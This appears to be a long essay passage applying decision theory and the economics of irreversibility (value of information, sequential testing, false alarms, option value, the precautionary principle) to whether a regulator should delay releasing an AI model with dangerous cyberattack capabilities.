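So far we have assumed that the evidence arrives instantly. Let q be the chance that a real danger does its damage before the regulator can act on the evidence. In terms of the three clocks, q is the chance that H, the time until the harm, is shorter than E + R, the time needed to get the evidence and respond to it.

If the regulator waits for a perfect answer and the danger is real, it loses 100 with probability q and otherwise pays 5. On average, waiting costs

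0.10 × [100q + 5(1 − q)] = 0.5 + 9.5q.

Acting now costs 5, so waiting is better as long as q is below about 47%.

For the imperfect study, a real danger that has not yet struck costs 24 on average, because there is an 80% chance of catching it and paying 5 and a 20% chance of missing it and losing 100. The regulator also pays 0.45 on average for blocking harmless models. Waiting for the study costs

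0.10 × [100q + 24(1 − q)] + 0.45 = 2.85 + 7.6q,

which is less than 5 as long as q is below about 28%. If the study itself costs 1, the limit falls to about 15%.

It may be easier to think about q in weeks. If a real danger has a 5% chance of striking in any given week, q reaches 26% after six weeks and 30% after seven. At that rate, the regulator should wait up to six weeks for the study and up to twelve for a perfect answer. In the regulator's actual case, no customer has the model until its release in six weeks, so q stays close to zero for any study that finishes a week before release. It isn't quite zero, because the attacks of summer 2026 happened during testing.

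### Which assumptions matter most

The table below varies the probability and the loss but keeps the cost of acting at 5 and the study the same. The last two columns give the highest q at which waiting is worthwhile.

| Probability | Loss | Value of perfect answer | Value of study | Highest q, perfect answer | Highest q, study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 4.5 | 3.15 | 100% | 88% |
| 10% | 100 | 4.5 | 2.15 | 47% | 28% |
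| 10% | 200 | 4.5 | 0.15 | 23% | 1% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 4.5 | 0 | 5% | never |
| 5% | 100 | 4.75 | 3.33 | 100% | 88% |
| 20% | 100 | 4 | 0 | 21% | never |

The study's value depends heavily on the size of the loss. If the loss doubles from 100 to 200, the study goes from being worth a 28% risk of delay to being worth almost none. The break-even probability falls to 2.5%, and a clean result leaves the probability of danger at 2.4%, barely low enough for the regulator to allow the release. Once the loss passes about 208, even a clean result can't justify the release.

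The bigger the possible loss, the better a study has to be before it can justify doing nothing, which weakens the case for answering a warning of catastrophe by asking for another study. With a loss of 1,000, the study would have to catch at least 96% of real dangers to be worth anything. Even with a loss of 100, missed dangers account for 2 of the regulator's total expected loss of 2.85. Halving the study's misses would reduce that total by 0.95, while halving its false alarms would reduce it by only about 0.23. Testers of dangerous AI capabilities should usually give priority to reducing misses, even if this leads to more false alarms.

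Evidence is worth most when the regulator's starting probability is at the break-even point, where the decision is closest, and it is worth less as the probability moves away in either direction. If the regulator starts at 20%, even a clean result would leave the probability at about 5.3%, so the regulator would still block the release. On these numbers, the study is useful only if the starting probability is between about 0.7% and 19%.

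### Knowing when to stop testing

A regulator that can run one test can usually run another, so it needs a rule for when to stop. The statistician Abraham Wald devised one for testing military equipment during the Second World War and published it in 1945. Until then, statisticians normally fixed the number of tests in advance. Under Wald's rule, the regulator looks at the evidence after every test and then accepts that the danger is real, accepts that it isn't, or tests again.

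Under the rule, the tester multiplies together the likelihood ratios of the results so far. Testing stops with an alarm once the product rises above (1 − β)/α, and with an all-clear once it falls below β/(1 − α), where α is the tolerable rate of false alarms and β the tolerable rate of misses. If both are 5%, the limits are 19 and about 0.053. A bad result from the study above has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.10, or 8, and a clean one has a ratio of 0.20/0.90, or about 0.22. If the first two results are bad, the product is 64 and testing stops with an alarm. If both are clean, the product is about 0.049 and testing stops with an all-clear. If they disagree, the product is about 1.8 and testing continues.

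This method takes fewer tests on average than any other with the same error rates, and Wald found that it often saved about half of them. But the regulator has to choose the error rates, and 5% for both would be a bad choice here because missing a real danger costs twenty times as much as blocking a release. The regulator can instead use its own costs to decide, before each test, whether the result would be worth the price and the delay.

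After one bad result the probability of danger is 47%, and a clean result on the next test would lower it only to 16%, which is still above the threshold. One more test can't change the decision, so the regulator should block the release, although under Wald's 5% limits it would have kept testing. Two clean results would bring the probability slightly below the threshold, to 4.2%, but the option of running both tests is worth only about 0.36. The expected loss from a 1% chance that a real danger would strike in the meantime is larger than that.

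After one clean result, by contrast, a second test is worth 1.34, because a bad result would raise the probability from 2.4% back to 16%. A regulator that always retests after a clean result and blocks after a bad one lowers its expected loss from 2.85 to about 1.74. People tend instead to recheck bad news and accept good news.

All of this assumes that the tests are independent. If they aren't, the regulator should pay for a different kind of test.

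### Harms that spread

Some harms build up over time instead of happening all at once. Suppose the danger, if real, is already doing damage, and a perfect answer will let the regulator stop it. The loss from waiting is then 0.5 plus a tenth of the damage done in the meantime, so waiting is better than acting now until that damage reaches 45. If the damage grows by 1 every week, the regulator can wait 45 weeks. If it starts at 1 and doubles every week, it reaches 32 after five weeks and 64 after six, so the regulator can wait only about five weeks.

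Underestimating how long a study will take also does much more damage when the harm is doubling. If a study due in four weeks arrives two weeks late, the steady harm rises by 2 units, while the doubling harm rises from 16 to 64.

In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue for acting early against harms that spread quickly through connected systems. They write that the costs of delay are often multiplicative for such harms, while the costs of acting early, such as requiring extra safeguards, are often "linear and additive". They compare early action to closing borders in a pandemic, which works best before the disease is widespread, when officials know least about it. The case for acting can therefore weaken as the evidence gets stronger, because there is less harm left to prevent. They suggest that policymakers may need to change safety standards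 based on interim results of adversarial testing, without waiting for the final ones.

The mathematics is right, but it applies only to harms that spread. Malicious code that copies itself from one machine to another could spread like a disease. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice harms each user separately, so the damage grows only in proportion to the number of users. Kolt and colleagues recognise this and say the central question is how closely an AI system is connected to other systems. They don't estimate how fast any particular AI harm would grow. The costs of early action aren't always linear either. They can compound if one country's rule pushes developers elsewhere or if other rules come to depend on it.

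### The price of crying wolf

A false alarm may cost the regulator more than the 5 it spends on blocking the release. If companies and the public stop believing the regulator, they may ignore its next warning even if the danger is real. Nobody seems to have measured this effect for AI, but there is a fair amount of research on American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms.

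*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004. With other factors held constant, tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. The national share of false alarms fell over the same period, and Simmons and Sutter estimate that this reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

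They did not recommend simply issuing fewer warnings, though, because longer notice of a tornado saved about as many people as were lost to false alarms. They concluded that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

Death counts are hard to dispute, but they don't show what people did when they heard the warning. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed people within a month of a severe storm. In counties with more false alarms, people were less likely to have taken shelter. But most respondents thought their area had few or no false alarms, and how many they thought there were didn't predict what they did. It's hard to see how false alarms that people hadn't noticed could have made them complacent,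 so something else about those counties may explain the result. Trainor and colleagues urge considerable caution, and the underlying correlations were very weak.

Later studies have not settled whether false alarms make people less likely to act on warnings. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, ran four surveys with about 4,000 people in the American Southeast. The local rate of false alarms didn't predict whether people had taken protective action, but those who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have done so. After a false alarm, people mostly reported relief and gratitude, and 58% said it would make them more likely to listen to the next warning, though what people say they would do is weak evidence. *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions*, a survey of 419 people in Japan after a tropical storm in 2023, found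 no significant effect.

*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found that people who thought their tornado warning system was inaccurate trusted the weather service less, and that people with less trust were less likely to say they would take cover. The pattern held for both missed tornadoes and false alarms, so a regulator can't protect its reputation just by withholding warnings.

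All of these studies compare places or people that may differ in other ways, so the cleanest evidence comes from an experiment. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, had people in the UK decide over ten rounds how much to pay for protection against extreme weather. They randomly gave people either accurate forecasts or forecasts that produced false alarms in almost half of all rounds. People who got the false alarms paid less for protection after a warning, but this effect was small compared with the effect of the probability stated in the forecast. People kept responding to that probability even after many false alarms.

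The effect is probably real, then, but smaller than most people who invoke the boy who cried wolf seem to assume. To include it in the calculation, suppose each false alarm the regulator acts on costs another 2 in lost credibility. Acting now then costs 6.8 on average, while following the study costs only 3.03 because the study identifies most of the false alarms. The study is now worth 3.77, and the regulator should be willing to wait for it even if q is as high as 50%. A missed warning also costs credibility, which favors acting now.

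The experiment also suggests that publishing the probability along with the warning would be an easy precaution. If the regulator announces a 10% chance of danger and nothing happens, its warning was not obviously wrong.

### When nobody trusts the probability

Every calculation above starts with a probability, and it's not clear that anyone has one worth using for the largest AI risks. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this about the risk of human extinction from AI in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024).

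Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. The second is to calculate the probability from a reliable theory. Physics provides one for asteroid strikes, but there is no such theory of how AI and its governance will develop. The third is to point to a good record of predictions, but they argue that skill at predicting elections is little evidence of skill at predicting extinction, and that nobody can tell from a record whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who is always exactly right and another who is identical but never gives a probability below 1%. With a standard scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell which was better.

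Estimates of the risk vary. In a months-long tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median expert forecaster put it at 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Participants had a financial incentive to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that a government restricting people's freedom should be able to explain why, and that a made-up number is not an explanation. They therefore put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, and say that governments should choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible.

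Their objection is much weaker for the regulator's problem, because people can repeatedly test whether a model attacks other machines and check the results against what happens after release. For extinction, though, the criticism of the numbers seems mostly right, and averaging more guesses wouldn't fix them.

One reply is that the regulator may not need the exact probability. It only needs to know whether the probability is above the break-even point, C / L. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 10,000 and a measure would prevent it. If the measure costs 1, it breaks even at a probability of 0.01%, far below both medians in the tournament, so the typical member of either group should support it. If it costs 1,000, it breaks even at 10%, and the typical member of either group should reject it. The disagreement matters if the measure costs 100, because it then breaks even at 1%, and the typical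 AI expert should support it while the typical forecaster should oppose it.

This also gives a government something it can explain to the public, which is part of what Narayanan and Kapoor ask for. But its first weakness is that somebody still has to estimate how well the measure works. If it removes only a tenth of the risk, all three thresholds become ten times higher, and the measure costing 100 fails for both groups. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under the researchers' direction, makes a related complaint about forecasts. An official who is told that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a given policy would change that chance.

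The second weakness is that a large enough loss can justify almost any measure. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, the break-even probability is zero and every measure passes, however expensive. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal punishment outweighs everything else. Anyone who uses break-even analysis for catastrophes has to choose a finite figure for the loss and defend it.

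Robust decision-making, which researchers at RAND developed, goes further. It is a method for finding a choice that does reasonably well whichever probability is right. Here are the regulator's expected costs for three probabilities of danger, again assuming a loss of 100.

| | 1% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Never act | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Follow the study, q = 0 | 0.74 | 2.85 | 5.2 |
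| Follow the study, q = 30% | 0.96 | 5.13 | 9.76 |

If waiting is safe, following the study is never more than 0.2 worse than the best option, so a regulator with no idea which column is right can choose it comfortably. If there is a 30% chance that a real danger strikes first, following the study could be 4.76 worse than acting now, while acting now could be 4.04 worse than following the study. Acting now is then slightly safer, and the regulator can conclude this without deciding which of the table's probabilities is right. The result still depends on which probabilities the table includes, and removing the 20% column would make the study preferable again.

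Sarma and colleagues recommend something similar for governments facing highly capable AI. They point out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They want officials to use forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for. This fits with Narayanan and Kapoor's advice, because preparation is usually cheap enough to be worthwhile across most of the disputed range of probabilities.

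This calculation doesn't help much with expensive restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor reject those and say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. That is also a judgement about a risk they say nobody can estimate, so it needs the same kind of justification they demand from the other side. If they are right, though, no break-even probability could justify such a restriction, since it would cost money and increase the danger. People who disagree about such a restriction should probably spend less time on the probability of doom and more on whether the restriction would work.

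## When the harm or the rule cannot be undone

So far the regulator has lost the full 5 as soon as it blocked the release. Most real measures can be withdrawn before the full loss occurs. A regulator that delays a model for a month and then learns that the alarm was false can lift the delay and avoid the rest of the loss. Other measures are almost impossible to withdraw, and some harms are permanent. These differences can change the right decision even if the probabilities and the amounts at stake stay the same.

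### Option value

Economists first worked this out for decisions about developing wilderness. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when a society should develop wild land if it can't restore it afterwards but may later learn how much it is worth. Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year.

Suppose a company wants to dam a valley. The dam is worth 10 if the company builds it now and 9 if it builds in ten years. The wild valley is worth either 0 or 18, with equal chances, so it is worth 9 on average. If the only choice were to build today or never, building would be better, because 10 is more than 9. But suppose that in ten years people will know the valley's true value. If they wait, half the time they will keep a valley worth 18, and half the time they will build a dam worth 9. Waiting is therefore worth 13.5 on average,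 which is more than the 10 from building now, even though the valley's average value has not changed.

Waiting is better because the dam is permanent. If the company could remove it and restore the valley at no cost, it could build now and take the dam down if the valley proved valuable. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known, and it counts in favour of whichever option is easier to reverse.

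Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's book *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994) applies the same idea to business. Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) had already described the two conditions that create the problem. A company usually can't recover what it spends on a factory, but it can put off building it until it knows more about prices and costs. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980), Bernanke gives the rule that such a company should invest only when delay would cost more than the information gained by waiting is worth.

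The environmental and business versions of option value differ slightly. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how they are related, and *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) gives the exact relation. Arrow and Fisher's version, which economists call quasi-option value, measures how much learning adds if the valley stays wild for now, which in the example is 13.5 − 9 = 4.5. Somebody deciding whether to build the dam needs Dixit and Pindyck's version, which measures how much better it is to keep the valley and learn than to build at once, or 13.5 − 10 = 3.5.

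### Irreversible harms and irreversible rules

Option value seems to favour caution about AI. A company that delays releasing a model can still release it next year, but it can't recall the weights once it has published them, and nobody can undo a catastrophe that kills a large part of humanity.

But rules and their effects can be hard to undo too. A start-up that went bankrupt during a ban won't reopen when the ban ends, and a medicine that arrives three years late can't help the patients who died in the meantime. Even the prospect of a stricter rule can reduce innovation. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites a study by Galasso and Luo which found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after an extension of product liability law became possible.

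The economist Robert Pindyck's *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (1998) analyzes both kinds of irreversibility together, which an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits leaves out. A policy against pollution has a sunk cost, meaning money that nobody can get back, such as the price of new filters for power stations. This is a reason to wait. But the policy also has what Pindyck calls a sunk benefit, which is a reason to act now, because it prevents permanent damage.

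*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) gives a worked example. A government can spend $2 billion to stop emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year, and 2% of the accumulated pollution disappears each year. In ten years the annual damage will turn out to be either $10 or $30 a ton, with equal chances. With a discount rate of 4%, stopping the emissions now prevents damage worth $2.5 billion, so an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits favours acting now.

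If the government waits ten years and acts only if the damage is high, it saves $1.33 billion on average, because it pays later and half the time never pays. The extra pollution does $1.24 billion of damage. Waiting is therefore better by $87 million, but fairly small changes to the assumptions can reverse this.

| Assumption | Better choice | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | Wait | $87 million |
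| Pollution disappears half as fast | Act now | $162 million |
| Government can recover 90% of the cost if it reverses the policy | Act now | $98 million |
| Future damage is $0 or $40 a ton | Wait | $506 million |

The second and third rows show the effect of each irreversibility. Early action is more attractive when pollution lasts longer, and when the government can reverse its policy cheaply. With the original numbers, though, the government would reverse the policy after good news only if it could recover at least 62.5% of the cost, so the right to reverse it is worth nothing if the refund is smaller.

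The last row is more surprising, because greater uncertainty about the damage makes waiting better even though the worst case has got worse. The government will act in the bad case whether it decides now or in ten years. Waiting helps only if the damage turns out to be low, because the government then avoids spending $2 billion to prevent very little damage. The lower the damage in that case, the more waiting helps. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle."

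Uncertainty about AI is not generally a reason to wait. Pindyck's models favor waiting because adopting the policy commits society to a whole future path of spending, while waiting another month adds only one more month of pollution. He says this result depends on the policy being irreversible, and that assuming complete irreversibility may be extreme. The case for waiting is much weaker when a developer is about to publish a model's weights, because one day of inaction can make the entire harm irreversible, while an order to hold the weights back for a month commits society to very little.

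In *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, Sims says that for environmental policy, the irreversible costs of acting, which include sunk costs and political inflexibility, often matter more than irreversible damage. Pindyck also stresses the political side, since a policy is hard to adopt and hard to change afterwards. This is more relevant to a major AI law than to a temporary order that a regulator issues under powers it already has.

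### A block that the regulator can lift

The regulator from the earlier sections faces a 10% chance of a loss of 100. Suppose blocking the release still costs 5 in total, with 2 due at once and the other 3 due only if the regulator keeps the block in place. If the regulator waits and then has to block the release, it still pays the full 5.

Suppose too that a perfect answer will arrive later. If the regulator blocks the release now, it pays 2 for certain and 3 more in the 10% of cases where the danger is real:

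2 + 0.10 × 3 = 2.3.

The expected loss from waiting for the same answer is still 0.5 + 9.5q, where q is the chance that a real danger does its damage first. This is less than 2.3 only if q is below about 19%. When the regulator couldn't recover any of the 5, the limit was 47%. If a real danger has a 5% chance of striking each week, the regulator should wait at most four weeks for the answer instead of twelve.

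Being able to lift the block avoids a loss of 3 in the 90% of cases where the alarm is false, which reduces the average loss by 2.7. A regulator should therefore be willing to accept a larger potential loss from a measure that it can withdraw. For example, a block that caused a loss of 4 at once and 3 more if kept could lose 7 in total, but its average loss would be 4.3, which is less than the loss of 5 from a permanent block.

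Being able to lift a block is less useful if the evidence is unreliable. The earlier study catches 80% of real dangers and wrongly flags 10% of harmless models. If the regulator blocks the release now and lifts the block after a clean result, it loses 2 immediately, an average of 0.51 from keeping the block on flagged models, and an average of 2 from dangers the study misses. The total is 4.51, hardly better than a permanent block. The highest q at which waiting for the study makes sense falls only from 28% to about 22%.

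The calculation also assumes that the regulator really will lift the block. Let s be the chance that it stays in place after the answer has shown that the alarm was false, perhaps because no official wants to take responsibility for removing it. Acting now then costs

2.3 + 2.7s.

If s is one half, the loss from acting is 3.65, and waiting is better when q is below about 33%. If s is 1, the block is permanent in practice and the limit returns to 47%. So two people who agree about the danger can still disagree about a temporary ban if one of them doesn't believe it will be temporary.

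Whether the harm can be reversed matters just as much. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, it may be able to switch the model off after the first attack and limit the damage to 20. The expected loss from waiting for the answer is then at most 2, so waiting is better than blocking the release now, however likely an attack is before the answer arrives. If the developer plans to publish the weights, nobody can switch the model off everywhere, and the possible loss is still 100. The same test result can therefore justify blocking the publication of the weights but not a release on the developer's own computers.

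### Whether expected learning justifies more caution

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) show in *Scientific progress and irreversibility* that people who expect to learn more about a danger should be more careful in the meantime only if their attitudes to risk meet certain conditions.

Gollier and colleagues use a model with two periods and a product that may prove toxic. The damage comes in the second period and depends on total consumption, as with carbon dioxide or asbestos. They ask which of two societies, with the same product and the same beliefs about it, should consume less in the first period. In one society, scientists will report on the product's toxicity before the second period, while in the other nobody will learn anything.

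Expecting the report has two opposite effects on how much people consume now. They can adjust their later consumption to the danger once they have the report, so they have less need to cut back now. But they will also consume a lot if the report is reassuring, and it may not be conclusive, so they can expect to take on more risk later. People who like to prepare for a riskier future will therefore cut back now.

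Economists call that second tendency prudence. A prudent person saves more when their future income becomes less certain. This differs from risk aversion, which is a dislike of gambles that leads people to refuse even fair bets. If v(x) is the satisfaction a person gets from having x, absolute risk aversion is −v″/v′ and prudence is −v‴/v″. Gollier and colleagues find that expected learning justifies more precaution now only if prudence is more than twice absolute risk aversion. They call such conditions "quite restrictive but plausible."

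Economists often write the satisfaction from an income x as x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where a higher γ means more risk aversion. Absolute risk aversion is then γ/x and prudence is (γ + 1)/x, so the condition holds only if γ is less than 1. This means that doubling someone's income must add more to their satisfaction the richer they already are. If a doubling is worth the same to rich and poor, the prospect of learning doesn't change how careful people should be now. If it is worth less to the rich, as many economists assume, the prospect of learning justifies less precaution.

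Gollier and colleagues find that the analysis is basically the same with or without irreversible consumption. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* is more favourable to caution and concludes that the preference for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had recognised. It also finds that the preference fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods, which in the family of functions above means a high γ.

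A danger may still be serious enough to justify precaution whether or not anybody expects to learn more. But politicians can't cite forthcoming research alone as a reason to act now or to wait. The model also describes harm that builds up with consumption, which fits a gradual loss of skills among people who rely on AI better than it fits a sudden disaster.

### Learning with time or through use

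Two papers reach opposite conclusions about how fast a society should adopt AI. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which every industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, and the damage is proportional to its capability. If harm appears, some of the industries that switched cannot go back. The paper's example is schools, which may be unable to stop using language models even if the models prove bad for learning.

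An industry should switch when its extra output is greater than

μ × λ × η × loss.

Here μ is the probability that the technology is harmful, λ is the rate at which a real harm would become apparent, and η is the chance that the industry can't switch back. The loss is the present value of all the damage and lost output that would follow if it couldn't switch back. If η is zero, the whole product is zero, and the industry should switch as soon as the new technology is more productive. In the model, the only reason to wait longer is that the switch might be irreversible.

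Every year without a disaster makes people more confident that the technology is safe. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the technology starts with a 20% chance of being dangerous, and if it is, the harm takes 20 years to appear on average. After 20 years without a disaster, that chance falls to about 8%. In their model, adoption should start in the industries where the possible damage is smallest, spread slowly, and then speed up. If half the industries can't switch back to the old technology and the damage is between one and five times an industry's output, full adoption takes about 40 years.

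That figure is for a new technology whose productivity grows by 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one. If the new technology's productivity grows by 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because a technology that improves faster also does more damage if it goes wrong. Most of the value of fast-growing benefits also lies in the distant future, so a short delay loses little of it. The result reverses for industries where the possible damage is smaller than the technology's output.

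Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies left to themselves adopt the technology too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. They suggest taxing its use, or keeping it out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen. But they warn that their conclusions depend on their assumptions and that there is a "huge amount of uncertainty" about the numbers.

Joshua Gans rejects the assumption that people learn about a technology's harm at the same rate however few of them use it. Acemoglu and Lensman defend the assumption by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Gans calls this "lab learning" and argues that some harms appear only when people use a technology in the real world. In his model, the chance of discovering a real harm is proportional to the level of adoption, so nobody learns about the harm by waiting without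 using the technology.

Suppose, for example, that full adoption of a technology brings benefits of 1 in each of two equally important periods but, if the technology is harmful, also does damage of 5 in each. If nobody could learn anything, a planner who thinks there is a 15% chance of harm would adopt the technology fully, and one who thinks the chance is 22% would not adopt it at all. If a laboratory would discover a real harm half the time, Gans's model gives the following levels of adoption in the first period.

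| How people learn, and whether they can go back | 15% chance of harm | 22% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 100% | 0% |
| Only through use, reversible | 100% | 100% |
| Only through use, irreversible | 71% | 44% |
| In the laboratory, reversible | 100% | 0% |
| In the laboratory, irreversible | 0% | 0% |

The more pessimistic planner should adopt the technology fully if use is the only way to learn about it and adoption can be reversed. The planner expects to lose 0.1 in the first period (1 minus 22% of 5), but will then know whether the technology is safe. There is a 78% chance that it is, in which case it is worth 1 in the second period. If adoption is irreversible, both planners should adopt the technology partially, because they need to use it to learn about it but don't want every user trapped if it proves harmful.

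Neither assumption fits every AI risk. Gans thinks lab learning works when laboratory conditions resemble real use, as they often do for drugs and building materials. He is more doubtful when the effects depend on how people respond. For example, generative AI might discourage students by making assessment harder, but it might also help them learn in the longer term, and which effect is larger would be hard to measure in a laboratory. Acemoglu and Lensman also use generative AI in schools as an example of something that schools may be unable to undo. Both papers can be right about schools, in which case the answer is partial adoption.

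A model that attacks other computers is closer to the laboratory case, since testers can study it without releasing it to customers. They can't learn everything that way, because tests differ from real use. But this is a poor reason to release such a model widely, because the damage may be permanent.

Gans's model probably overstates the case for fast adoption, because it makes learning proportional to the share of people who use the technology. A trial in 200 schools might reveal harm to students almost as reliably as adoption in every school, since a trial's accuracy depends mostly on how many schools it includes, not on their share of the total. But small trials would miss harms that appear only at scale, such as the effect on wages when most employers use the same system.

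*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a company that can adopt an AI system fully, wait, or pay for such a trial, which it can abandon. More uncertainty about future AI makes both waiting and the trial more valuable, and the trial is better than waiting if what the company learns is worth more than the trial costs. Tewari works for an investment firm, and his model leaves out harm to anyone outside the company. A regulator would have to weigh that harm, along with the trial's cost, against the value of what the trial teaches.

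Societies can also make AI adoption easier to reverse, and in a column Gans calls for institutions and infrastructure that would do this. A hospital that keeps its old records system running can switch off a faulty AI system at once, while one that has dismissed the staff who knew the old system may have to keep using the AI until it finds a replacement. Gans's paper also recommends funding alternative AI designs that the market neglects, because otherwise people may have nothing to replace the dominant design with when they discover its flaws.

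### The precautionary principle

Many environmental laws and treaties contain a precautionary principle, a rule for how governments should act when the science is unsettled. Its weak form is only that uncertainty is not an excuse for inaction. The 1992 Rio Declaration applies it to threats of serious or irreversible damage, and says that a lack of full scientific certainty should not delay "cost-effective measures." A 1995 French law likewise requires that the cost of the measures be acceptable.

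The weak form is hard to disagree with, but it doesn't specify which measures are cost-effective or how much evidence is enough. Gollier and colleagues describe the principle as "devoid of practical content," although they think it can provide a basis for regulation. The regulator's calculations already satisfy the principle, since they often justify blocking a model that is probably harmless.

Under the strong form, governments must prevent an activity that might cause serious harm until its supporters show that it is safe. This moves the burden of proof from the regulator to the developer, which has some appeal for AI because developers hold much of the evidence and earn money from the release. But no test can prove that a model is completely safe. Even a clean result from the imperfect study leaves a 2.4% chance of danger, so a regulator that demanded certainty would never allow anything.

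The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a more basic objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Precautions create risks of their own, so a principle that forbids every risky choice also forbids the precautions. A country that closes its nuclear power stations may burn more coal, and a regulator that demands more evidence about a drug may leave patients untreated. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice some risks and ignore others.

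The objection applies to the regulator because security teams could use the blocked model to find holes in their software before criminals do. Suppose that without the model there is an extra 6% chance of some other attack that causes a loss of 100. Blocking the release then has an expected loss of 11, with 5 from the block itself and 6 from the added risk, while allowing it has an expected loss of 10. The regulator should allow the release, even though the model itself is as dangerous as before.

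Still, although every choice has risks, the risks aren't equal. People who needlessly delay a technology for a year lose that year's benefits but can correct the mistake afterwards. If the technology causes human extinction, all later benefits are lost and nobody is left to correct the mistake. Sunstein accepts much of this and proposes a narrower principle for catastrophes that still accounts for the downsides of precautions.

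This is a good reply as long as the precaution couldn't itself lead to a catastrophe. A country that bans an AI system it might need to stop a deadly pandemic risks catastrophe either way, so it has to compare the probabilities after all. This problem is more likely with a long ban than a short one, because there is more time for a pandemic to occur. Supporters of a short, reversible delay need to show only that the catastrophe is plausible, that the delay would make it less likely, and that the delay's downsides are acceptable. Supporters of a permanent ban have to show much more, including that the world won't later need the banned system.

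## Choosing a first response

A short, reversible delay needs less justification than a permanent ban, and some responses need even less. The regulator with the alarming test result could gather more evidence, build up its own staff and powers, help likely targets defend themselves, restrict the model for a while, or ask for a lasting limit or a ban. These responses get more expensive and harder to undo in roughly that order, although replacing the software in every hospital would cost a country more than delaying a release by a week.

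### Five kinds of response

Gathering evidence gives the regulator a better estimate of the danger. A developer can hand over its records in days, and outsiders can often repeat a test in weeks. Gathering evidence makes sense when some possible result would change the decision and the harm is unlikely to happen before the result arrives. It fails when the developer chooses what to show, or when officials ask for another study to avoid deciding.

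Preparedness makes later responses faster, but it takes years to build because a government has to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and establish legal powers. It is most useful when officials can't yet say what the danger will be but know they would respond too slowly. It can fail if the experts leave for better-paid jobs or nobody dares to use the legal powers.

Protecting likely targets reduces the damage from an attack, whoever the attacker is, so the money is not wasted if the AI alarm proves false. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and shut down the July 2026 intrusion on its own. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wants governments to do more to protect likely targets (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*). A bank can disconnect a model in a day, but replacing old software across a health service takes years. Somebody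 also has to know what the targets are.

A temporary restriction gains time. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some internal work on its upcoming model Astra until it had stronger security controls, after the model reached a threshold for carrying out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. A developer can impose a restriction immediately, and a regulator with the right powers can impose one in days or weeks. This suits risks that might cause harm before better evidence is available. But the time is wasted unless somebody uses it to test or fix something, and competitors may continue their own work in the meantime.

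Lasting limits and bans protect people even after officials stop paying attention. They usually need a new law, so they take years. They suit dangers that are well established and likely to persist. They fail when legislators restrict the wrong thing and can't easily change the law afterwards.

A regulator can combine these responses. It could ask for the developer's records, warn the banks, and hold the release for a month while outsiders repeat the test. It also doesn't have to try the mildest response first. If the developer is about to publish the model's weights, asking for records and waiting for a reply could be a serious mistake.

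### Enforcing existing law and waiting

Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer on technology policy, argues for "permissionless innovation" in AI. As Winter and Bullock (2026) summarise it in *Radical Optionality*, the government would enforce existing laws and help the industry regulate itself, for instance through voluntary standards. Similarly, Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to depart from existing rules only once they understand how much more risk AI poses than ordinary computer systems do.

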